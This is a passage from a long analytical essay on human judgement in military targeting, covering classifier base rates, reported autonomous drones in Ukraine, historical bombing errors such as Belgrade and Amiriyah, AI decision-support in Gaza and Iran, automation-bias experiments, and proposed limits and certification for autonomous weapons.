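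The base-rate problem also affects human observers. An observer who wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the 1,000 civilian vehicles would make 20 false selections, twice as many as the classifier. Sometimes the alternative to a classifier is an ordinary shell. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that some experts would eventually require weapons to carry AI, because a shell cannot detect what it is about to hit, while an AI system could at least abort the strike.

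That last argument works well for software that can only stop an attack people have already directed at something, but it is much weaker for software that chooses the target. A shell aimed at a known gun position and a drone searching a valley for guns put different people at risk, and adding a camera to the drone doesn't make the two comparable.

Base rates are usually less of a problem for human observers because they rarely judge 1,010 vehicles one after another with no other information. The soldier on the ridge was watching one truck at a suspected ammunition depot, where the chance that a truck was military was far higher than 1 in 100 before the soldier looked at it. An army could give a classifier some of the same advantage by using it only in places with few civilians.

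Sharkey's reply to Arkin, as Amoroso and Tamburrini summarise it, was that foreseeable technology gave no support to the idea of robots applying the law better than humans. A fair comparison could test both men's predictions, and it would need several things that the experiments described above lack:

- People and software would have to judge the same scenes, with civilian vehicles as common as they are in the places where the army means to fight.
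- The scenes would have to include surroundings that the software had never encountered, altered vehicles, deception, and people who were wounded or surrendering.
- The people should work as they really do, under stress but with radios, colleagues and the option to wait. A lone volunteer looking at still pictures would be the wrong standard.
- Testers should count civilian objects selected for every lawful target found, record whether the mistakes are scattered or all alike, and also try people and software together.

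The test would have to be large. If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* different civilian vehicles, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its false-flag rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 0.1 per cent, roughly the rate required for nine in ten selections to be correct, they would need to test about 3,000 different civilian vehicles with no errors. Thirty pictures each of 100 vans would not be enough, because pictures of the same van are nearly identical.

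If the software made fewer mistakes than people in such a test, it would be hard to keep arguing that people should choose targets because they are less error-prone. Objections that don't depend on error rates, such as Article 36's, would remain.

### Weapons that already select targets this way

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) still described drones with machine learning as needing an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. An earlier CSIS report found that Ukrainian systems typically didn't find, select and attack targets by themselves. Evidence of weapons that do all three by themselves has since accumulated, but the public accounts contain no figures on how often these weapons pick the wrong object.

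The most detailed account is CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. It draws on Ukrainian examinations of wreckage, interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels. Drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, but those it recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link. They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running neural networks, and reportedly used YOLOv5, a widely available network that finds objects in images. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous weapon.

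The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody was steering these drones at the end, but weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, because a drone without a link could also be flying to a stored position. The software matters more on that point, but the description of it is a little confusing. CSIS writes that the drone recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion rather than by meaningful categories, whereas YOLOv5 normally assigns every object it finds to a category. If the drone does rely on contrast and motion, it is less discriminating than the classifier in the base-rate example.

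CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as independent target selection, but an operator may have been involved, because the incident predates the earliest drone recoveries CSIS describes, and the drones recovered then still had modems.

The best-known case is the strike on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer reported in The New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Ukrainian officials and drone experts said it was then meant to select the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank, which it had learned to recognise. The drone crashed into a wall on the way.

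Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. The computer's memory wasn't encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine stored images of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of target the drone was built to attack. Reporters photographed Nvidia computers in the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the article didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the account of the software comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. Even so, the physical evidence makes this a stronger case than most.

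People chose the petrol station, and the drone seems to have been looking for what its makers intended, so this isn't a case of a classifier confusing one kind of object with another. Local air-defence officials said Russia was aiming these test attacks at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. If the station had no military use, attacking it was unlawful however well the software recognised the tank.

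Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays, as unconfirmed, a claim that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. There is even less evidence for a self-targeting version of Russia's Shahed drone, the MS001. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* relies on statements by one Ukrainian general. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that autonomous weapons are now reaching the battlefield in Ukraine, but it repeats other people's reports.

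In January 2026, a small drone flew over a snowy Swedish test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The drone relied on a map that people had drawn, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). A pilot stood by with a continuous link but never intervened, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026). The demonstration shows that a small drone can carry out every step from detection to attack, but one success on a test range is weak evidence of what the same drone would do on a road with a thousand civilian cars.

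## When a person approves a target without judging it

When a classifier chooses the target, no person marks it. In other attacks, a person marks the target and the weapon hits the marked spot, but nobody has properly judged what is there. Armed forces made this mistake long before they had software to suggest targets.

Approving a target without judging it is different from a guidance failure. In February 1991, British aircraft attacked a bridge in the Iraqi city of Falluja with laser-guided bombs, three of which failed to guide. *The Means and Methods of Attack*, an account of the Gulf War bombing by the human rights group Middle East Watch, reports that one of the three hit a market. In the attacks described below, most of the bombs went where people had aimed them.

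### What the crews could see

In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The committee worked mainly from public documents, and NATO answered its questions about particular attacks only in general terms, so some facts are uncertain.

On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo for well over an hour. They killed about 70 to 75 people and injured about 100, many of them refugees travelling by car, tractor and cart. At least some of the bombs were laser-guided GBU-12s. The pilots identified the targets themselves. One saw dark green vehicles of uniform shape near a burning house and concluded that they were carrying the Serb forces who had been setting fire to villages.

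The pilots were flying at 15,000 feet (about 4.6 kilometres) or higher, above the Yugoslav air defences, and looked at the vehicles with the naked eye. A person with normal eyesight can separate details about a sixtieth of a degree apart, which is 1.3 metres at that distance. A tractor and trailer five metres long would have been less than four times that length. NATO said afterwards that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the naked eye. The video therefore seems to have been better evidence than the naked-eye view the pilots relied on, though it isn't clear whether anybody studied it during the attack.

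Here the crews could have stopped between bombs. They identified a large convoy as military at 12:16 and bombed it three minutes later. At about 12:40 somebody questioned the target because Serb convoys were not usually that big, and at around 13:00 the crews were ordered to suspend the attacks until the target could be verified. The committee thought the crews could have benefited from an earlier look at lower altitude, but it did not find them or their commanders reckless enough for criminal charges.

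A month later, NATO aircraft attacked what NATO called a military camp and command post near the village of Korisa, first with two laser-guided bombs and then with more bombs, some of them unguided. As many as 87 civilians died, mainly refugees. Intelligence had listed the site as military, and the pilot, arriving at 11:30 at night, saw the silhouettes of vehicles. The silhouettes fitted the intelligence, but the pilot could not tell from them who else was at the site. A NATO general explained that a pilot would not be able to see anybody asleep in a house. NATO maintained that the target was legitimate, and there is some evidence that Yugoslav forces had put the civilians there as human shields.

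### A train on the bridge

On 12 April 1999, an electro-optically guided bomb hit a passenger train at Grdelica in Serbia, and at least ten people died. A crew member aims this kind of bomb using the picture from a camera in its nose. NATO had assigned the crew a railway bridge, which the ICTY committee considered a lawful target. The crew launched the bomb from many miles away and did not see the train until the bomb had almost reached the bridge.

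General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, said that the train appeared with less than a second to go and that the crew could no longer divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German researcher, disputed the timing. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* cites a German newspaper's report that NATO had shown the cockpit video at three times its real speed. NATO's spokesman said that analysts sped up the tapes to get through them all. The committee thought that, even on Wenz's figures, the crew had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

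By the formula given earlier for laser-guided weapons, moving the impact point 100 metres with seven seconds left requires an acceleration of about 4 metres per second squared, less than half of gravity. With one second left, it requires 200 metres per second squared, about 20 times gravity. So the crew could not have diverted the bomb if Clark was right, but if Wenz was right, they might have steered it off the bridge, provided that they recognised the train at once and the weapon still accepted commands.

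Neither estimate explains why the crew dropped the second bomb. After the first strike, the crew circled back and aimed at the other end of the bridge, where smoke and cloud hid the view. The train had slid along the bridge, and the second bomb hit it too. By then the crew had known for minutes that a passenger train was at the target. Clark said that the pilot believed he still had to accomplish his mission. The committee agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate, but its members disagreed about whether the second attack involved recklessness. The crew seems to have treated the decision to attack the bridge, made before the train arrived, as still valid.

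### The shelter at Amiriyah

Before dawn on 13 February 1991, American F-117 aircraft dropped two laser-guided bombs on a reinforced building in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. Both hit the building, killing civilians who were sheltering there for the night. Middle East Watch puts the number of civilians killed at between 200 and 300.

Intelligence staff had chosen the building after intercepting military communications from it and seeing military vehicles outside. The US Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) calls it a command bunker with barbed wire, camouflage and armed guards, and maintains that it was a lawful target. A European journalist who went there after the attack told Middle East Watch that he saw no camouflage or barbed wire. Nearby residents gave conflicting accounts of whether the building had held communications equipment.

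The coalition had told aircrews not to release bombs over populated areas without positively identifying the target. That rule could prevent an attack on the wrong building, but the F-117 pilots had the right one, and they could not have told from what they saw who was under three metres of concrete and steel.

Somebody could have found out earlier that civilians were using the building. An American general acknowledged that in 1985 it had been an air-raid shelter. One man who lost his wife and five children told Middle East Watch that they usually went in at about five in the afternoon and came out at about seven in the morning. US officials suggested that reconnaissance had missed the civilians because they arrived after dark. Middle East Watch replied that this doesn't explain why nobody saw them leave in daylight, and argued that the United States should have warned civilians that it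 no longer regarded the building as a shelter.

Even if the building did contain a command post, the people who approved the attack did not know about the civilians, a fact that mattered to their decision. The Department of Defense itself writes that coalition forces might have held off if they had known.

### When the crew only delivers the bomb

On 7 May 1999 an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav procurement agency. An intelligence officer had the agency's street address, but none of the three maps available showed the building. The officer estimated the building's position with a land-navigation method that gives only an approximate location, and mistook the embassy for the agency.

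Several later reviews failed to catch the error. Reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with information an analyst had entered in a database, a check that the ICTY committee calls circular. No military or intelligence database used in the review had the embassy's correct location, and nobody consulted anyone likely to know what the building was. Late in the process, another intelligence officer began to suspect that the location was wrong, but the senior managers who could have stopped the strike never heard about it. The committee held that the aircrew bore no responsibility, because others had given them the wrong target.

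Crews often depend on other people's work in this way. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who interviewed more than 50 military practitioners, describes a typical case on the ICRC's blog. An F-16 pilot is assigned to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely civilian harm and a recommended weapon. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the area, the bomb's computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers intelligence about it or assesses whether the attack is lawful.

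Ekelhof thinks control is "distributed" among many people, so the question should be whether the organisation as a whole controls its important decisions, rather than whether this pilot has meaningful control. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), she adds that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work.

Ekelhof is right that the pilot's part in the attack reveals little. The crew of the B-2 that bombed the embassy in Belgrade could have done everything her pilot does. Her pilot's attack rests on a sound decision and theirs on a mistake entirely because of what happened before take-off. But the embassy case also shows that when control is distributed among many people, each can assume that somebody else has checked the target. Nobody in the chain that approved the Belgrade attack knew what the building was, whereas the commander in the earlier example,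 who had watched the truck for hours, knew what it was carrying.

### From finding a target to accepting one

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets but does not apply force itself. It can combine drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted calls and old intelligence files to produce a list of proposed targets. A person then approves or rejects each one.

The soldier on the ridge started without a conclusion about the truck and collected evidence until it seemed good enough to justify an attack. Somebody reviewing a list starts with the conclusion that each entry is a target, and naturally asks whether there is any reason to reject it. If the reviewer has seen nothing that counts against the entry, approval can feel like the safe choice. The reviewer may also need a reason for rejecting it that will satisfy a superior, while approval needs no explanation.

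The software also selects what the reviewer sees. If it shows only the evidence that led it to propose a building, the reviewer can confirm that the evidence fits the proposal, much as the reviewers in 1999 confirmed that the coordinates matched the database. The reviewer may also have to check many targets quickly. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a fighter pilot whose drone supplies a rapid list of targets, including a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly tagged as a threat. The pilot might overlook the error in the rush.

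A weapon sent to a target from such a list is not autonomous under the UN expert group's definition, as long as a person determines the specific target. The definition doesn't specify how much that person must know.

### What is known about Gaza

Israel has used two systems called Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and to search large databases of suspected fighters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as established. The dispute is about what people did with the recommendations.

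Early press reports said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike after Lavender proposed a person as a target. The Israeli military has said Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. Based on later reporting, Kahn and colleagues judge that the claim about seconds-long reviews was probably wrong. They think the results reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement.

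That correction changes who is responsible, but it doesn't show that anyone judged each target. A commander who accepts a certain level of confidence has decided how many mistakes to tolerate across the whole list. Analysts may still have examined each person carefully. To find out, investigators would need to know what evidence the analysts saw besides the system's output, and how often they rejected a name.

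### Iran and the school at Minab

The United States used a platform called the Maven Smart System in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps used 20 people, while the cell had used more than 2,000.

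If one team had reviewed 1,000 targets one after another in 24 hours, it would have had 86 seconds for each:

24 × 60 × 60 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 86.4 seconds

This doesn't show that anybody worked that quickly, because many teams can work in parallel and staff had probably prepared most of the first day's targets well before the war. A month of striking more than 400 targets a day is harder to prepare for. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what its designers intended, but that the people using it may have been unable to keep up.

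On the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Most public information about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) relays in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that the review attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. Bloomberg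 also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

The US military had not officially accepted responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), and the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by late October. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person could have relied on the same outdated record that caused the software's error.

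The embassy bombing shows that people can make this kind of mistake without AI. Those involved got a building's location wrong, relied on incomplete databases, and ran a review that did little more than check those records against each other. So the central dispute about Minab is whether Maven made such an error more likely, for example by taking over work that analysts used to do slowly, and only the full inquiry could answer that.

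### Experiments on deference to advice

Several experiments have tested how readily people change a judgement when a machine disagrees. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds apiece, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

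Participants didn't know that the robot's opinions were random, although it had told them it could make mistakes. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed with them. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so 67.3 per cent of the time. A robot that showed its opinion only in a text box was almost as persuasive as one that spoke and had a face.

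In the first experiment, participants' initial answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it disagreed with a correct one. Someone who always gave way when the robot disagreed would have been right about 28 per cent of the time in those rounds (100 − 72.1). Participants' final answers were right 53.8 per cent of the time, which is between the results of always giving way and never doing so.

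When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. This added confidence may matter as much as the reversals, because an officer whose guess matches the software's will see little reason to look further.

Holbrook and colleagues say that the task did not resemble real military procedure. Participants were students or members of the public, relied on a half-second memory, and couldn't gather more evidence. The study had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people defer to machines in particular.

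In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with an adviser in a command-and-control simulation, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. The cadets then chose among five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again.

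The two groups changed their judgements at almost the same rate (49 and 48 per cent), although they were too small to rule out a moderate difference. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so a change wasn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment is better evidence that advice can change a life-or-death judgement, even among people in military training.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to tell from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then made a suggestion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished testing, and whether its suggestion was right.

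The cadets changed 6.5 per cent of their answers and the civilians 11.6 per cent. Summary statistics in the same paper give 14 and 23 per cent, a similar ratio. These figures can't be compared with Holbrook's, because Holbrook's cover only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that military education helps people to trust AI appropriately. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to change their answers. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The cadets also gave way almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). That would be sensible in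 a real headquarters, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, seems to depend a good deal on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies but not in four others, all of which had experts doing tasks that suited their work. Where experts did a real task and still showed the bias, it was much weaker.

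This evidence suggests that uncertain people rely on whatever advice they get, from a human or a machine. If they do, the particular danger of software may be that it can make many suggestions and give the same wrong one to many people. The evidence doesn't establish how often officers approve bad targets in a war.

### When software improves the check

People also make mistakes by ignoring machines. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

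Ekelhof argues that new targeting technology can reduce human control but can also increase it by helping people understand the situation better. Software could compare this week's satellite image of a site with last year's and flag a new wall, playground or entrance. If video had been recorded, it could search a month of footage for families leaving a bunker at seven in the morning. The Yeshiva World reports that after Minab, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using AI this way is reasonable, provided the checking software uses different information from the software that made the list.

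Checking targets well takes time. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewers have one ten-hour day to check them all.

| Type of review | Time per target | Reviewers needed | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record that the software used | 1 minute | 2 | 10% | 45 |
| Checking recent images and a separate source | 30 minutes | 50 | 80% | 10 |

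Both reviews put a human in charge of every decision. An army that introduces the software to save staff will be tempted to choose the review that needs fewer people. But it could instead use the staff time saved on searching to provide the other 48 reviewers, in which case the software would have improved verification.

Adding a person doesn't guarantee a better result. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. This counts against assuming that a human reviewer will catch what the software misses, though it isn't evidence that AI makes people worse, because the better one was sometimes the AI. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who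 has approved 300 good targets in a row may therefore hardly look at the next one.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest two designs that may help, which are making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation and showing it only on request. Either would make the reviewer's task more like the soldier's, because the reviewer would first have to form an opinion about the building. The evidence Holbrook and colleagues cite comes from a study of planning healthy meals, so the idea is promising but still needs testing on targeting decisions.

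### When a mark expresses a judgement

Laser designation applies human judgement to a target only if somebody has made a judgement about that object, and these cases help to specify what that requires. It doesn't have to be the person holding the laser or pressing the switch who meets these conditions, but somebody in the chain must meet the first three together:

1. **Evidence about this object.** The person knows something about the particular building or vehicle and who is in it, beyond its presence on a list. At Amiriyah, officials knew about the signals and the vehicles outside but not about the families.
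2. **An independent source.** Some of the evidence comes from somewhere other than the record behind the proposal. The reviewers of the embassy target had nothing of the kind.
3. **Current information.** The evidence is recent enough for what could have changed. A picture of a bridge can be weeks old, but a crew needs to know within seconds whether a train is on it.
4. **Time and freedom to refuse.** The person can ask for another look, or say no, without being punished for slowing things down. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks for the same in civilian oversight, where overriding a system should carry no career cost.
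5. **A way to stop the attack.** Doubts must reach somebody who can act on them in time. At Djakovica this took about 20 minutes, and before the embassy bombing it never happened.

The conditions allow for honest mistakes. A soldier who watches a depot for an hour and mistakes rakes for rifles has still judged the target, though wrongly. The conditions exclude a person who would have approved the target whatever the evidence.

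An army could test whether its reviewers judge the targets they approve by putting targets it knows to be wrong, such as a clinic or a school that has replaced a barracks, on their lists in exercises and counting how many they reject. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training with known errors for civilian overseers. The exercise would have to run at the speed of a real campaign, because reviewers who catch nearly every wrong target when they have half an hour for each may catch very few when they have one minute.

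## Limits set in advance when no person marks the target

An officer who sends a drone to search a stretch of road can't look at each target before the attack, as someone reviewing a list of proposed targets can, because the drone hasn't found any yet. The officer can still restrict the drone's area, time and type of target, and someone with the power to stop the drone can watch it. The army can also test the drone beforehand and keep records. Each measure restores part of what laser designation provides, but none of them involves a person pointing at one particular vehicle.

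### Area, time and number of attacks

A soldier who marks a target with a laser knows where the bomb should explode to within a few metres, and when to within seconds. An officer who confines a drone to an area for an hour knows the place and time much less precisely. The value of these limits depends mostly on how many civilian vehicles they keep out of the drone's view.

Suppose a drone searches for military vehicles on the edge of a town. There are 50 civilian vehicles in the area when it arrives, and 5 more drive in every minute. The drone's software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles it sees. The average number it will flag is:

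*F* = *f* (*N* + *rt*)

Here *f* is the rate of false flags, *N* the number of civilian vehicles at the start, *r* the number that arrive per minute, and *t* the length of the search in minutes. For an hour, this gives:

0.01 × (50 + 5 × 60) = 3.5

The table compares this with a search over farmland, where there are 2 civilian vehicles at the start and another arrives every five minutes.

| Search area | Duration | Civilian vehicles seen | Average number wrongly flagged |
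|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of town | 60 minutes | 350 | 3.5 |
| Edge of town | 10 minutes | 100 | 1 |
| Edge of town | 1 minute | 55 | 0.55 |
| Farmland | 60 minutes | 14 | 0.14 |
| Farmland | 10 minutes | 4 | 0.04 |

Shortening the search near the town from an hour to a minute cuts the errors only about sixfold, because 50 vehicles were already there when the search began. Keeping the search at an hour but moving it to farmland cuts them 25-fold. A shorter search also leaves less time for the area to change between the officer's last look and the attack.

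A cap on the number of attacks limits how much damage a drone can do. A drone that may attack only once can destroy at most one civilian vehicle, but the cap does not make that attack more likely to hit a military target. Limits on area and time also leave the drone to choose which vehicle to attack within them. Area limits depend on navigation too, since a drone that has lost its satellite signal may leave the area without detecting it.

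### Tanks, buses and people

Limits on the type of target help most when an object's type settles its legal status. The law treats some objects as military because of their nature, and others only because of their location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, so correctly recognising one with a sensor answers most of the legal questions about the object. A bus is military only while it carries soldiers, but it looks the same from above when it doesn't, so even a sensor that recognised buses perfectly couldn't show which ones an army may attack.

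In August 2026 the ICRC asked the UN expert group to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC claimed only that such objects carry a "significantly lower risk" of being civilian when the weapon strikes. Some risk remains, because a tank's crew may be surrendering. Limits on target type also can't settle whether an attack is proportionate, for example when a tank is parked beside a school.

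The restriction would limit armies considerably. Autonomous weapons could not attack vehicles that are military only by use, such as a commercial lorry carrying shells or the pickups that insurgents drove in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had already made a similar distinction when it fired radar-guided Brimstones at armour in the Libyan desert but wanted a laser for vehicles that looked civilian. Earlier drafts of the UN text contained the restriction, but the drafters had removed it by the summer of 2026.

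The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any such weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine, and any whose target profile represents people. The ban depends on what a weapon's sensors are set to detect, so it would not cover a weapon that targets tanks, even though the attack would kill the crews inside.

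No type of person can be targeted the way a tank can, because soldiers become protected when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups might acquire or modify them. Those two concerns apply to many weapons. The argument about surrender and wounds is stronger because the weapon's sensor would have to recognise both.

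### A supervisor who can stop the attack

Supervision restores the power to call off an attack, and can do so better than switching off a laser. The supervisor needs a working link, a useful picture and enough time. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, points out in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act. A drone diving at 20 metres a second covers only 10 metres in that time, so for drones the important delay is the time the supervisor takes to understand what is on the screen.

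Cummings describes a case from April 1994 in which people with working radios failed to stop an attack. The pilots of two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One person on an American radar aircraft supporting the patrol had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters never received that information. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

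If a supervisor has only a veto, an attack goes ahead unless the supervisor acts, whereas a laser-designated munition has no marked target until a soldier points the laser. Requiring the supervisor to approve each attack would remove this problem, but not the temptation to accept whatever the software has selected.

### Certification in place of control

Cummings doubts that "meaningful human control" is a useful demand. An operator who presses a release button from 4,000 miles away has some control, as does a pilot who has seconds to redirect a bomb while worrying about enemy missiles, but neither is well placed to judge the target. She would instead require "meaningful human certification" at two layers. First, senior people certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. Second, engineers and the armed forces must show by objective testing that the weapon can identify and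 engage that target better than people would.

Her best example is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which can fly more than 1,000 miles and hit a building to within metres. It navigates by matching the ground below with stored maps and doesn't use machine learning. The record she describes is impressive, but a person chooses the building before launch, as with a bomb sent to coordinates. The missile therefore shows that testing can make guidance trustworthy, though it provides little evidence that testing could do the same for a weapon that selects its own targets.

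For moving or unexpected targets, Cummings requires proof that a weapon is "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances", and in 2019 she thought no system using learned vision could meet that requirement. Her example was software that recognised a school bus in its normal position but not in unusual ones. Her position is therefore closer to that of her opponents than the phrase "certification in place of control" suggests. They disagree mainly about what should happen if a weapon ever passes, because Cummings thinks armies would then be obliged to use it.

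Image recognition has improved enormously since 2019, but testers still have to anticipate where an army will fight, because a classifier that does well in familiar surroundings may fail elsewhere. Simulations can expose failures in complex software, but they can't show that no others remain. Stop Killer Robots went a little too far when it warned the expert group that simulations can indicate the behavior only of simpler, deterministic weapons.

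Certification also needs an examiner who doesn't depend on the buyer or the seller. Cummings would end American weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, to give them a reason to report weaknesses. Pressure can also come from the customer. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, recounts that in early 2026 the US government pressed the AI company Anthropic to change terms that forbid the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that such models were "simply not reliable enough", and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk.

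An officer can learn from testing how often a type of weapon has picked the right kind of vehicle in certain conditions. This is useful evidence for deciding whether to launch the weapon, but it isn't evidence about the particular vehicle the weapon will find.

### Records for investigators

A good record of a drone attack would show who launched the drone, which limits they set, which software version it carried and which image it matched. It could not show who chose the vehicle, because no person did. The drone usually destroys itself in the attack, so the image, which is the most important part of the record, may be lost unless the drone transmits it beforehand.

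Amoroso and Tamburrini explain why a list of names may not be enough. The commander, the supervisors, the manufacturer, the programmers and the lawyers who reviewed the weapon could each say that they played a limited part and that the weapon's behaviour was unpredictable. International criminal law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a court might find that none of them met this requirement.

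Records of the limits would help in some of these cases. If a log shows that an officer ordered an hour's search beside a market on market day, a prosecutor can point to that order as reckless. The log is much less useful if everyone acted carefully and the software made a mistake that no test had revealed. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group that responsibility is only possible if people have meaningful control over the weapon. A reckless officer can surely be responsible without such control, but Stop Killer Robots is right that a record can't make up for a missing human decision.

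### The argument that limits are enough

Wood (2026) defends weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch, which he calls "off-the-loop" systems. He argues that some accounts of meaningful human control amount to bans, because a weapon could satisfy them only if it never operated fully autonomously. In his view, people can establish control beforehand by limiting where and how a weapon operates, specifying what it may attack, and tying each use to a definite human decision. He calls a weapon used this way "will-extending" and contrasts it with a "will-offloading" weapon, which replaces the user's will.

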